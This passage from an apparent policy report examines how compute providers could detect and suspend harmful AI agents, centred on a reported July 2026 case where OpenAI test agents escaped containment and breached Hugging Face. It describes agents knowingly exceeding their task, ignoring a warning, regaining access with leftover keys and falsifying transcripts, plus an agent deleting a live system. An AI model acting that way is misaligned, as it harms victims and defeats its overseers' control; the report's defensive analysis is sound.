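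Many schemes also relied on notices, and neither the Australian nor the American code required more than an email. Email was less effective than quarantine in the customer trials, so schemes that depend on it will probably reduce infections less.

The German and Spanish figures support the claim that ISPs contacted few customers, although the number of infected customers is an estimate. The weak triggers are well documented, and the trials show directly that quarantine outperformed email. But the claim that these weaknesses explain the flat national results is still an inference, because no evaluation compared countries that quarantined customers with countries that only warned them, or measured infections before and after ISPs adopted a stricter trigger.

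Other explanations are possible. Most of the Mirai infections in the trials disappeared without any notice to the owner, which limits how much even a well-run scheme can add. For Windows malware, Asghari and colleagues think automatic updates and automatic removal tools are among the strongest measures, because they work without the owner reading or doing anything.

For a better test, a government could ask randomly chosen ISPs to quarantine every eligible customer for six months while the rest carried on as before, and then compare infections across their whole networks. In the Dutch evaluation, van Eeten and colleagues recommended experiments on which notices work best. An experiment with whole ISPs would also show whether large-scale quarantine can reduce a country's infections, which no trial has yet tested.

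## What a compute provider can see and stop

ISPs could see where a household's traffic went but not what it was for, so they mostly relied on outsiders to tell them about infected customers. A company that rents out machines can see much the same about an AI agent. The companies that supply the model or the agent program can often read what the agent is doing, but they may not control the machine it runs on.

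### What each supplier can observe

| Supplier | Can normally observe | Cannot normally observe |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Its tenant, power use, total network traffic | Which of the tenant's customers is using which machine |
| Cloud or GPU rental company | Account and payment details, type and number of machines, running times, destinations and volume of traffic, outside complaints | Contents of encrypted traffic, purpose of the customer's programs |
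| Model host | Account and payment details, prompts, the model's outputs | Effects of an action, unless the agent reports them in its next prompt; the operator's identity, if a platform stands in between |
| Agent platform | The operator's account, instructions and permissions, the agent's actions and their results | Programs the agent has left running on other people's machines |

Heim and colleagues say a cloud company has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the work takes. Finer details require access to the customer's code and data. The basic information suits their aim of finding very large AI projects, but it is little help in detecting harm, because an agent that answers customers' emails and one that guesses passwords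 could put the same load on the same machine.

A compute provider can learn more from traffic. A machine that suddenly contacts thousands of addresses may be attacking them, but a harmless price-comparison agent might do the same. The provider will often need a complaint from a victim to tell the difference.

Encryption hides the contents of traffic but usually not its destination. A cloud company controls the hardware, so it could often look inside a customer's machine, but contracts generally restrict this and the law limits how far a provider may monitor its customers. Confidential computing removes the option by encrypting the machine's memory while programs are using it, with keys that the provider does not hold. A hospital, for example, may have good reasons to want this. The provider can still see how much traffic leaves the machine and shut the machine down.

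A model host can see more because its model has to process each prompt in readable form. Some contracts with business customers limit how long the host may keep prompts or who may read them. Even a host that reads every prompt can misjudge what it is for. In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to use a freely downloadable model on its own machines. A rule that made model hosts cut off anyone whose prompts looked like hacking would sometimes cut off a victim that was still cleaning up after an attack.

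Some harm looks normal to everyone except the platform and the operator. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Outgoing traffic would probably not have revealed the problem. To notice it, someone would have had to compare the agent's actions with its task.

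Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and investigations about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The interviewees considered an agent's output the most reliable sign, especially if the agent did far more than its task required. Activity around the clock is a weaker sign because it is easy to mimic. They also recommend watching traffic to the companies that run the most capable models, since only a few cloud providers serve those models. This would not catch an agent whose operator runs a downloaded model at home. When Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, they noted that nobody had tested their methods on a confirmed incident, but one followed within weeks.

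### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped that environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, starting with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

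METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. They also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories, according to OpenAI, whose technical report of August 2026 supplies most of the following timeline:

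| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July incidents were not aware of its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced this to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it |
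| 5 July | Staff investigating a server failure found that someone had gained administrator access | They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the attackers' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
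| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again |

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its staff found it through a language model they use to sort through security signals. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and that day's alert was about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

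OpenAI should have been better placed than anyone, because it was the operator, hosted the model, and controlled the environment in which the agents ran. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June is the most instructive, because staff had correctly traced the suspicious activity to the test. They may have thought such activity was normal for a hacking test. Better detection would not have helped much if staff still had to decide, case by case, whether an alert justified stopping valuable work.

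#### How long it took

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI began stopping the test eight days after the agents first ran a command there.

The response was slow even on 19 July, when OpenAI was investigating an active intrusion into its own systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in one of OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another on 29 July.

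Something other than Hugging Face's defence may have helped end the attack. METR found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and its investigators do not know why.

OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the real warning might have come later.

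#### What the outside hosts did

The agents also used other companies' services, including those of Modal, a cloud company in New York. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters reported that a Modal customer had left an application open, letting anyone on the internet run code through it. From 9 July the agents used the application as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the agents had not compromised the company's own platform.

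The agents also used someone's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", to hold files and stolen credentials. OpenAI counted four such accounts in all, at four services. Its report describes no action by Modal or Organization 1 during the attack, and no warning from the cloud company whose machines OpenAI rented.

Each host saw a small part of the attack, and that part could easily have looked legitimate. Modal would have seen a paying customer's application running code for other people, which was roughly what its owner had built it to do. The storage service would have seen someone log in with a valid password and upload files.

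Much like the owner of an infected computer, Modal's customer had a careless setting that let others do harm. Requiring Modal to act could have closed one of the agents' routes, but it could not have stopped the agents, because they were running at OpenAI.

#### How reliable the accounts are

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the incident, so the account of what its staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. Much of that account embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe.

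OpenAI and Hugging Face say the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. A hosting company could not have determined which account was right, but it would not have needed to before acting.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

News reports and Modal's technology chief called the attackers rogue agents, which suggests that the machines turned against their makers. One objection is that OpenAI had told these agents to break into software, switched off safeguards, and let the test continue after an alert. Its models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. On this view, OpenAI lost control of a dangerous experiment, and the word "rogue" shifts attention from the company's decisions to the software.

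A post on Schneier on Security asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author released it as an experiment.

The objection is right about responsibility, but it does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "This is arguably unauthorized." The agent also noted that the step could be risky, but then returned to looking for a solution.

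"Harmful agent" is a more useful term for a hosting company because it describes the effect on the victim without assigning blame. The company can stop the agent because of that harm. Whether the operator was reckless matters more when deciding who should pay or whether the agent may restart.

### Ways to stop an agent

An ISP's main choice was between a warning and quarantine. A compute provider has more options:

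| Action | Effect on the harm | Effect on evidence | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing traffic | Stops attacks sent from the machine | Leaves memory and files in place, but the agent can still change them | Services that need the connection fail |
| Revoke credentials | Stops new use of those credentials | Leaves the machine untouched | Everything that shares the credentials stops working |
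| Pause and save the machine | Stops everything running on it | Preserves files, and memory if the provider saves that too | Services on the machine stop until it resumes |
| Suspend the account | Stops all of the customer's machines at that provider | Depends on what the provider preserves | All of the customer's services stop |
| Delete the account or machine | Stops it permanently | Destroys whatever nobody has copied | Customers may lose their work for good |

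**Blocking traffic** is the closest equivalent to a walled garden. A provider can block all traffic, or leave a connection open so the operator can inspect the machine. The second option is less disruptive for the customer, but it works only if the agent can't get around the block through anything it can still reach.

**Revoking credentials** is quick and precise, but it is easy to miss one. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents got back on the internet by another route on 8 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. Restarting a device infected with Mirai likewise removes the malware but leaves the device open to reinfection.

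A model host can revoke the key an agent uses to send requests to the model. The agent can then no longer choose its next step, but anything it has already set up may continue. In July the agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked for new commands. Without the model, these agents could not have sent new commands, but the program would have stayed on the servers, and the stolen passwords would have worked until Hugging Face changed them.

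**Pausing and saving a machine** is usually the best option. Many rented machines are virtual: software divides one physical computer among several customers. The provider can freeze a virtual machine and keep a copy of its memory and files, so the operator can resume later if the alarm was false. An ISP cannot do this to a customer's laptop. If the machine uses confidential computing, the saved memory stays encrypted, and investigators would probably need the customer's help to read it.

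Pausing one machine achieves little against agents that use many. Hugging Face said its attackers used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. By the time a provider identifies one sandbox, the agent may have finished with it, and any evidence not stored elsewhere is gone.

The records also need protection from the agents. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but a provider would be wise to keep its logs where agents cannot write to them.

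**Suspending the account** stops machines that the provider has not yet connected with the attack, but it also stops harmless work. A cloud company that suspended everything OpenAI rented from it could have interrupted services for millions of people to stop one test. To be more selective, it would have needed OpenAI to identify which machines were involved, and OpenAI is still building a tool to find and stop tests by type across the company.

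**Deletion** protects the victim barely more than a pause does, and it can destroy evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack largely because it recovered the agents' logs from the sandbox at Modal while it was fighting off the intrusion. If someone had wiped the sandbox at the first sign of trouble, those logs might have been lost.

### How a rented machine differs from a home line

The Delft researchers' idea of keeping small businesses out of quarantine would make no sense for compute providers, because most of their customers are businesses or organisations. These often have customers of their own, who may never have heard of the provider and would get no notice before a service disappeared.

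The provider would also have less time. Quarantined households took a median of 26 hours to get rid of Mirai, while the agents at Hugging Face took half that time to gain control of several groups of machines. The Delft ISP's abuse desk closed at weekends. Most of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

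A warning may not reach a person. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, found that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face. A notice in a household's web browser eventually gets the attention of someone who wants the internet back, but if only an agent reads the notice, the agent may treat it as another obstacle to its task.

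Quarantine confines a household bot fairly well because the device has no other connection, but an agent may have accounts at several providers, because its operator opened them or because the agent found someone else's password. In July the agents found 14 working sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset. Stopping an agent at one host could just move it to another unless the hosts share information quickly.

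Exchanging information helped solve the July case. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about the stolen credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Because the two companies held matching evidence, exchanging it earlier might have identified the source sooner. Abuse feeds gave ISPs a routine way to receive such evidence.

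If the operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, no compute provider is involved. Hugging Face's investigation showed that a useful model can run this way, and OpenAI expects openly available models to soon match the abilities of those in the July attack. Only the intermediate hosts the agent used and the ISP that connected the operator to the internet could then intervene. The ISP would again have to judge a customer from traffic it cannot read.

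### How web hosts respond to abuse reports

Web-hosting companies offer the closest direct evidence of how compute providers might behave, because they also rent space on machines to customers who can harm others. Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013), in *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, set up their own vulnerable websites with 22 companies, including 12 of the most popular. They then attacked these sites in five ways, including installing a fake bank page to collect passwords and imitating a bot infection.

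Free tools could have detected most of the attacks, but the great majority of the companies missed even simple signs. If a company had found nothing after 25 days, the researchers began sending it complaints. Only one of the 22 companies told its customer of a compromise after the first report.

These companies sold cheap shared hosting more than a decade ago, and the test sites were small accounts that earned them very little. A large cloud company has more staff and a bigger reputation to protect. A small firm that rents out GPUs by the hour may be more like the hosts in the study. The result suggests that a provider with an abuse address and the technical means to act may still not respond.

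The amount of detail in a report also matters. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) ran an experiment with websites that were spreading malware. They sent the responsible parties, including site owners and hosting companies, detailed reports about some sites, brief reports about others and none about the rest. Brief reports worked about as well as none, but detailed reports led to faster clean-up. After one day, 32 per cent of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those without any report. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent.

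A victim of a harmful agent should therefore send the host the times of the attack and some of the commands, for instance, along with the address and the complaint. Even with a detailed report, about two-thirds of the sites were still spreading malware a day later. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access within that time.

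## What the law requires of compute providers, and what has been proposed

Most of the web hosts that Canali and colleagues tested did little about complaints of compromised websites. Whether a cloud company may do the same with complaints about AI agents depends on where it does business. In the European Union, a host that ignores a well-founded complaint can lose its protection from liability. In the United States, federal law mostly leaves the decision to the company and its contract with the customer. Neither the EU nor the US has a rule specifically for compute providers whose customers' agents are harming other people.

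### Complaints to a European host

The EU's main law on online intermediaries, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers hosting, which it defines as storing information at a customer's request. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, list cloud computing and web hosting as examples.

A hosting company is not liable for what a customer stores if it does not know about illegal activity or content. To avoid paying damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The Act does not define "expeditiously" in hours or days.

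Suppose an online shop discovers that a rented machine in Frankfurt is guessing its customers' passwords. The shop can send a notice through the electronic channel that every hosting company must offer for reporting illegal content. The notice should explain why the activity is illegal, give its exact location online, identify the sender and include a statement of good faith. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal activity if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. Server logs would help the shop meet that test. The host must confirm receipt and later tell the shop its decision.

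The Act is better suited to web pages than to agents. Its procedures deal with "specific items of information", such as an illegal video, but an agent's program may be lawful even when its actions are illegal. The liability rule leaves some room for this because it refers to illegal activity as well as content. A court would probably accept that a machine full of stolen passwords qualifies. But an agent that accidentally overloads a small website may be breaking no law, and then the Act doesn't help the website's owner.

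A host that does nothing loses its exemption but does not automatically become liable. Under the recitals, the exemption only determines when a provider cannot be liable, so the victim still needs a claim under another law, such as national negligence rules. The risk of losing the exemption encourages hosts to act but does not require them to, though it puts more pressure on them than the voluntary ISP codes put on their members.

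Model hosts may have less protection. The exemption covers information that the customer provides, but not information that comes from the company. It also does not cover a company whose active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. When an agent queries a hosted model for its next step, the host's machines generate the answer, and it is arguable whether that answer is the customer's information or the host's.

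### Reasons, appeals and orders

A host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the customer a clear statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the host relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The host must send it no later than the date the restriction starts, but does not have to warn the customer beforehand. This suits fast-moving agents, because a provider can stop the machine first and explain the suspension later that day.

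Customers of an ordinary cloud company have fewer rights after that than customers of online platforms, which spread their customers' information to the public. The Act requires platforms to run a free complaints system, supervised by qualified staff, that stays open for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must also suspend customers who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning. Neither duty applies to a company that only rents out machines, so a business that it suspends by mistake may have to go to court if the company won't listen. The company must still enforce its terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way.

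Courts and authorities can also order a host to act. The Act regulates what such an order must contain and requires the host to report what it did, but other EU or national law must grant the power to issue the order. According to the recitals, orders should normally go to the provider that has the technical and operational ability to act against the specific item, to limit the effect on lawful material. For an agent, that would often mean approaching the agent platform before the cloud company, because the platform can stop one agent while the cloud company might have to stop the whole platform. This is sensible as long as the platform responds quickly.

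Hosts must also tell the police if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty could cover an agent that disabled a hospital's systems, but probably not one that stole a company's datasets.

The Act requires hosts other than small businesses to publish annual reports stating how many notices they received, what they did about them and the median time they took. These figures could be useful. Australia's voluntary code for ISPs never produced comparable ones. However, the reports sort notices by type of illegal content, so complaints about agents could be counted within a broader category.

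### How much a European provider must monitor

The Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they store or look for signs of illegal activity. An EU country therefore could not simply require cloud companies to inspect every customer's machine for harmful agents. The Act still allows monitoring in specific cases. A host that investigates voluntarily, diligently and in good faith does not lose its exemption from liability merely for doing so.

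Cybersecurity law partly has the opposite effect. The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022) requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage risks to the systems they use to provide their services, and to prevent or minimise the effects of incidents on their customers "and on other services". The European Commission set out the technical requirements in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). One of its recitals calls for monitoring that can promptly detect attacks from anomalous inbound and outbound traffic. A host would see unusual outbound traffic if a customer's agent started scanning thousands of addresses.

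The two laws are compatible if the provider watches traffic patterns without reading customers' files. But NIS2 is mainly about the security of the provider's own systems, and an agent can attack an outsider without disturbing those systems, as Modal said happened on its platform. The duty to report incidents is similarly limited to those that significantly affect the provider's own services. A regulator could use the words "other services" to argue that a provider should contain outgoing attacks, but they are too vague for a provider to work out when to suspend a customer.

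NIS2's requirements also depend on a company's size, its exposure to risk and the cost of the measures. Under the European Commission's rules, a company too small to meet some requirements can compensate with other measures, such as more monitoring and logging. A small firm that rents out GPUs could therefore comply with weaker safeguards than a large cloud company would need.

The EU's AI Act adds few obligations for compute providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides responsibility among providers of models, providers of systems built on them and deployers of those systems. A company that only rents out the machine is none of these. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems, and an agent may not be one. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August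 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper concludes that regulators lack suitable tools for overseeing agents continuously and intervening in what they do. A compute provider could supply one such tool, but the Act does not give it that role.

### American immunity and privacy statutes

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even if the service knew about the material. A complaint that would put a European host at risk of liability may therefore leave an American host protected.

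Section 230 does not clearly cover hacking, however. The victim of an agent's attack would complain that the host kept a machine running, not that it published something. Courts might decide that such a claim falls outside the section, although the victim would still have to show that the host owed it a duty of care. The section also protects companies that restrict objectionable material in good faith, but Congress had offensive content in mind, not network attacks. A provider that suspends an agent will probably get more protection from its contract with the customer.

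The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. The exceptions include the customer's consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that could cause death or serious injury. The rules for account records are looser, particularly when the recipient is not a government body. A cloud company could therefore find it easier to tell a victim which account an attack came from than to hand over the agent's files. The Act does not stop the company from pausing the machine the agent runs on.

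### When the state makes a provider search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. In the law journal article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines what happens when the government requires a cloud company to look at its customers' data.

If a company searches on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as a government agent, and the search then has to comply with the Fourth Amendment. Courts use several tests, which consider, among other things, whether the government compelled the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. The closest precedents involve child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report if they find it but don't have to look for. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law had required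 the scan. In *United States v. Bebris*, another appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

Under these precedents, a law that made cloud companies act on harm they already knew about would probably be safe, but one that made them search every machine would be much more vulnerable. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of the models customers train on their machines, so the providers could hardly claim that they were already doing so for their own purposes.

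If software flags a customer's data and no employee looks at it, the police may also need a warrant before they open it. Two federal appeals courts have held that police who opened such data went further than the company's own search, and two have held that they did not. This dispute affects what evidence a provider can pass on about an agent, but not whether the provider can stop the agent.

Encryption makes a compulsory search even harder. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer confidential computing, which prevents their own staff from seeing customers' data. Lu argues that customers who use such protection can reasonably expect privacy, like someone who locks a briefcase. Courts have not settled whether this is true of cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr rejects the comparison between encryption and a lock.

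She also argues that a law requiring companies to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She reasons that courts have recognised some code as speech, and that a company's encryption expresses its public position on privacy. This is the weaker part of her case, because courts distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function, and a tool for unlocking servers looks more functional than expressive. A 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over unlocking a phone might have tested the argument, but the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help.

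The table shows how Lu's analysis applies to increasingly intrusive demands:

| What the state requires | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Report computing use and payment details that the provider already holds | Probably lawful |
| Report harmful use that the provider already knows about | Probably lawful if the report is factual |
| Judge what a customer's model could do | Open to challenge, because it requires an opinion and not only facts |
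| Search customers' data for signs of misuse | May turn the provider into a government agent |
| Build a way around customers' encryption | Probably unconstitutional, in her view |

A duty to respond to victims' complaints would avoid most of these difficulties, because the victim supplies the evidence. Compulsory suspension raises a separate issue, because the Fourth Amendment also covers seizures of property, and the Constitution generally requires a fair procedure before or soon after the state deprives someone of property. A short emergency stop with a prompt review would be easier to defend than an indefinite suspension.

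### The plan to verify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would include the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

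According to Heim and colleagues, the plan would also have let the government require a provider to restrict an account, or a whole country's access, after a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. The government could not have used this power against American customers, or against a foreign customer whose model might cause harm later.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. The reports on model training were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an earlier order from Trump's first term, which the revocation did not affect. The rule was still a draft when Lu's article appeared in autumn 2025, so it did not bind providers.

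Critics said checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, and would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. Lu notes that a determined attacker could use stolen identity documents, a shell company or an account someone else had already verified. The checks would also have done little in July 2026, because OpenAI was an American company that its cloud provider presumably knew well, and the agents used other people's accounts. Verified identities would mainly help a provider reach an operator quickly after a complaint.

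### State laws and the White House accord

California came closest to a duty for compute providers. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Most of the bill was about AI developers, but one part applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

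- identify the customer and the business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records, including the IP addresses used for access;
- be able to promptly shut down all resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The last item resembles a duty to suspend, but it required only that the operator be able to suspend, and the bill did not specify when the operator had to do so. The requirement also applied only to customers with enormous computing needs, so a harmful agent on a small rented machine would not have triggered it. Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, and he warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not single out the cluster rules, so the veto is weak evidence of whether a narrower duty on hosts could become law.

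SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, dropped the cluster rules. It requires frontier developers, which train the most computationally demanding models, to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company such as Google has duties under such laws because it develops models, not because it rents machines to other people's agents.

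The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that its six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Some of them rent out computing power, but neither commitment covers how they should respond to a customer's harmful agent.

### What cloud contracts already allow

Providers already have the right to stop most harmful agents under their own usage policies, without a new law. Amazon's policy, as Lu quotes it, forbids customers to use its cloud "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" or to violate the rights of others, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Google's policy bans illegal activity and the distribution of viruses.

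The right to suspend comes from the main customer agreement. Amazon's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately by giving notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party, including a victim who has no connection with Amazon.

Google Cloud's standard terms are more cautious about suspension. If a customer breaks the use policy, Google asks them to fix the violation and may suspend the service if they haven't done so within 24 hours. It can suspend the service immediately when necessary to protect its own services or other customers, when it suspects that an outsider has gained access, or when the law requires it. An agent that attacks someone outside Google's cloud might therefore keep running for a day, which is longer than the agents at Hugging Face needed to gain administrator access.

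Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public. A company that depends on its cloud provider has good reason to ask for a longer notice period or a named contact before any suspension. Such terms protect the company from being suspended by mistake, but they could also delay the response to a real attack. A statutory duty would have to override these terms to be effective.

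Contracts give providers a right to act but no obligation to the victim, and ISPs were in much the same position. A cloud company that suspends a valuable customer by mistake will have an angry client, but if it does nothing, the only result may be a complaint that it never answers.

### Proposals for new duties

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers, of which enforcement is the most relevant to harmful agents. They point out that the US government would need new legal authority to make providers halt the training or use of a model. They suggest using this authority when, for example, a model is "actively causing harm" after its release. They also propose a process for appeals and corrective action.

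Providers already cut off customers' accounts routinely, but cutting off a dangerous model would mean finding every machine that runs it. Providers currently cannot do that without seeing customers' code or data. If several operators run copies of the same faulty agent, a provider that receives one complaint can stop that customer's copy but may have no way to find the others.

A provider could take enforcement action short of a complete shutdown, such as slowing a customer's work, reducing the available computing power or turning off only the suspicious workload. Slowing the work is a reasonable precaution when the concern is a model still in training. It is less useful against an agent that is stealing passwords, because that takes very little computing power.

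Heim and colleagues also write that any such law would require formal rules on when customers lose access, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. They do not say what evidence should trigger a suspension or how long it should last.

Lu recommends a narrower approach in which governments ask for objective measurements of computing use and for transaction records, but avoid demands that require access to encrypted data. She concedes that the system becomes less useful as regulators learn less. This trade-off is severe for harmful agents, because computing use alone rarely reveals them. Her argument therefore supports a system based on outside complaints more than one based on reports from providers.

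*From Compute to Coercion* uses international law to address hostile operations below the threshold of armed force, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns. States can have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to stop activity on their territory from seriously harming other states. The paper proposes that governments fulfil this duty by regulating cloud companies, including through targeted suspension of customers. It does not claim that the companies have such a duty under international law.

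The paper's most useful contribution is its list of factors for deciding how much to ask of a provider, including how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much it controls, what means it has and how much leverage it has over the customer. These factors allow different duties for each layer of suppliers behind an agent. For example, an agent platform that can read every action would have to do more than a data-centre owner that sees only total traffic. The weakness is that governments disagree about how far due diligence applies in cyberspace, and a state that rejects the duty has no reason to pass it on to its cloud companies.

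### Privacy, power and relocation

Privacy is the most obvious objection to giving compute providers these duties. Heim and colleagues reply that their plan would affect only a few large companies, and that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, not corporations. This is a fair defence of their own proposal, but it does not apply to harmful agents running on machines rented by individuals. A complaint-based duty addresses the objection better, because the provider only has to match an address and a time to an account, as ISPs did. However, it will miss harm that nobody reports.

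A duty to suspend would also give a few companies more power over other businesses. The largest cloud companies compete with some of their customers in AI and have invested in others, so they could be too quick to stop a rival's agent and too slow to stop a partner's. Heim and colleagues recognise that close ties between providers and developers create a motive to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Written reasons and a fast appeal would help in individual cases, but they would not reveal when a provider failed to suspend an agent it should have, so a regulator would also need to see the complaints.

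Governments could also abuse the power, for example by describing a critic's software as harmful. Limiting the duty to specific technical harms, such as unauthorised access to computers, would make this harder, but it would also leave out fraud and other harms that depend on what an agent tells people.

Finally, customers might move to countries with weaker rules. To address this, Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on a country's participation, but acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry. Controlling advanced chips would do little to stop small agents, which can run on ordinary hardware.

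A duty to suspend would probably cause fewer customers to switch providers than a duty of general monitoring. Most businesses do not expect their agents to attack anyone, so they have little reason to switch. Criminals do have a reason, and some will move. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this, because it applies to any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Foreign providers must appoint a legal representative in the EU, whom authorities can hold liable for violations. But the Act does not cover a host with no EU customers, even if an agent on one of its machines is attacking a hospital in the EU.

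## A duty to suspend harmful agents, step by step

A duty to suspend harmful agents would have to be written almost from scratch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none covers the servers that agents run on or the hardware beneath them.

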